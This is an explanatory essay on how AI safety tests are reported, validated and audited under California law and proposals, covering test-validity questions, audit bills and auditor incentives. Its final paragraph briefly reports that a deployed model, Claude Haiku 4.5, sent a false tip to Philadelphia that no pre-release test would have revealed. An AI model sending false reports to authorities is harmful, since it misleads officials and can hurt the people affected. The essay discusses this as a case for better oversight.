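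STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not the test, so a developer could document a weak test perfectly. But readers could then see that the test was weak. Detailed reporting also helps with enforcing laws like SB 53, because it is much easier to prove that a company ran two attempts when it reported 100 than to prove that "our model poses little risk" was false.

The Stanford brief by Salaudeen and colleagues helps with the next step, which is deciding whether the test supports the claim. It asks what a developer claims, what it tested, and whether the two match, and it divides the last question into five kinds of validity. A regulator could apply them to a claim that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon:

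| Kind of validity | What the regulator could ask |
|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover every important step, or only written knowledge? |
| Criterion | Do its results agree with those of an established test? |
| Construct | Does it measure practical help, or only memory for facts? |
| External | Would the result hold for users with better tools and more attempts? |
| Consequential | What harm could follow if officials misread the score? |

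Salaudeen and colleagues want developers to answer questions like these before anyone deploys an AI system in a critical field such as healthcare. The developer would have to name the claim that each test supports and explain why the test is valid evidence for it. This would reveal when a test is too narrow to support a broad claim, even if everyone involved was sincere, but it wouldn't detect invented results.

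Independent testing can check developers' claims about their AI systems, and California has slowly begun to build a system for it. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates government-approved organizations to verify AI systems, but doesn't make developers use them. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to whether the developer is liable but doesn't decide it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029, but doesn't require developers to hire one.

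On 18 November 2026, California went further, recommending compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are proposals, and Moses notes that a federal Justice Department task force targets California's AI laws.

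*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 as a first step. Regulating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks, so a law that produces evidence is valuable even if it prevents little harm directly. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which may prefer disclosure rules to stricter ones. But the report also calls for better outside evaluation and fuller incident reports, which would give developers less control over the evidence.

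Outside auditors have interests too. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who fails a model may lose a client, much as a bank could lose a client by rating that client's shares "sell". A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a fee that every developer pays regardless of the result.

Testers also see only what a developer gives them. No pre-release test of Claude Haiku 4.5 would have revealed the false tip it later sent to Philadelphia, but an auditor working inside Anthropic might have found it in the logs sooner. Newsom's executive order in September asked officials to consider embedding auditors this way.
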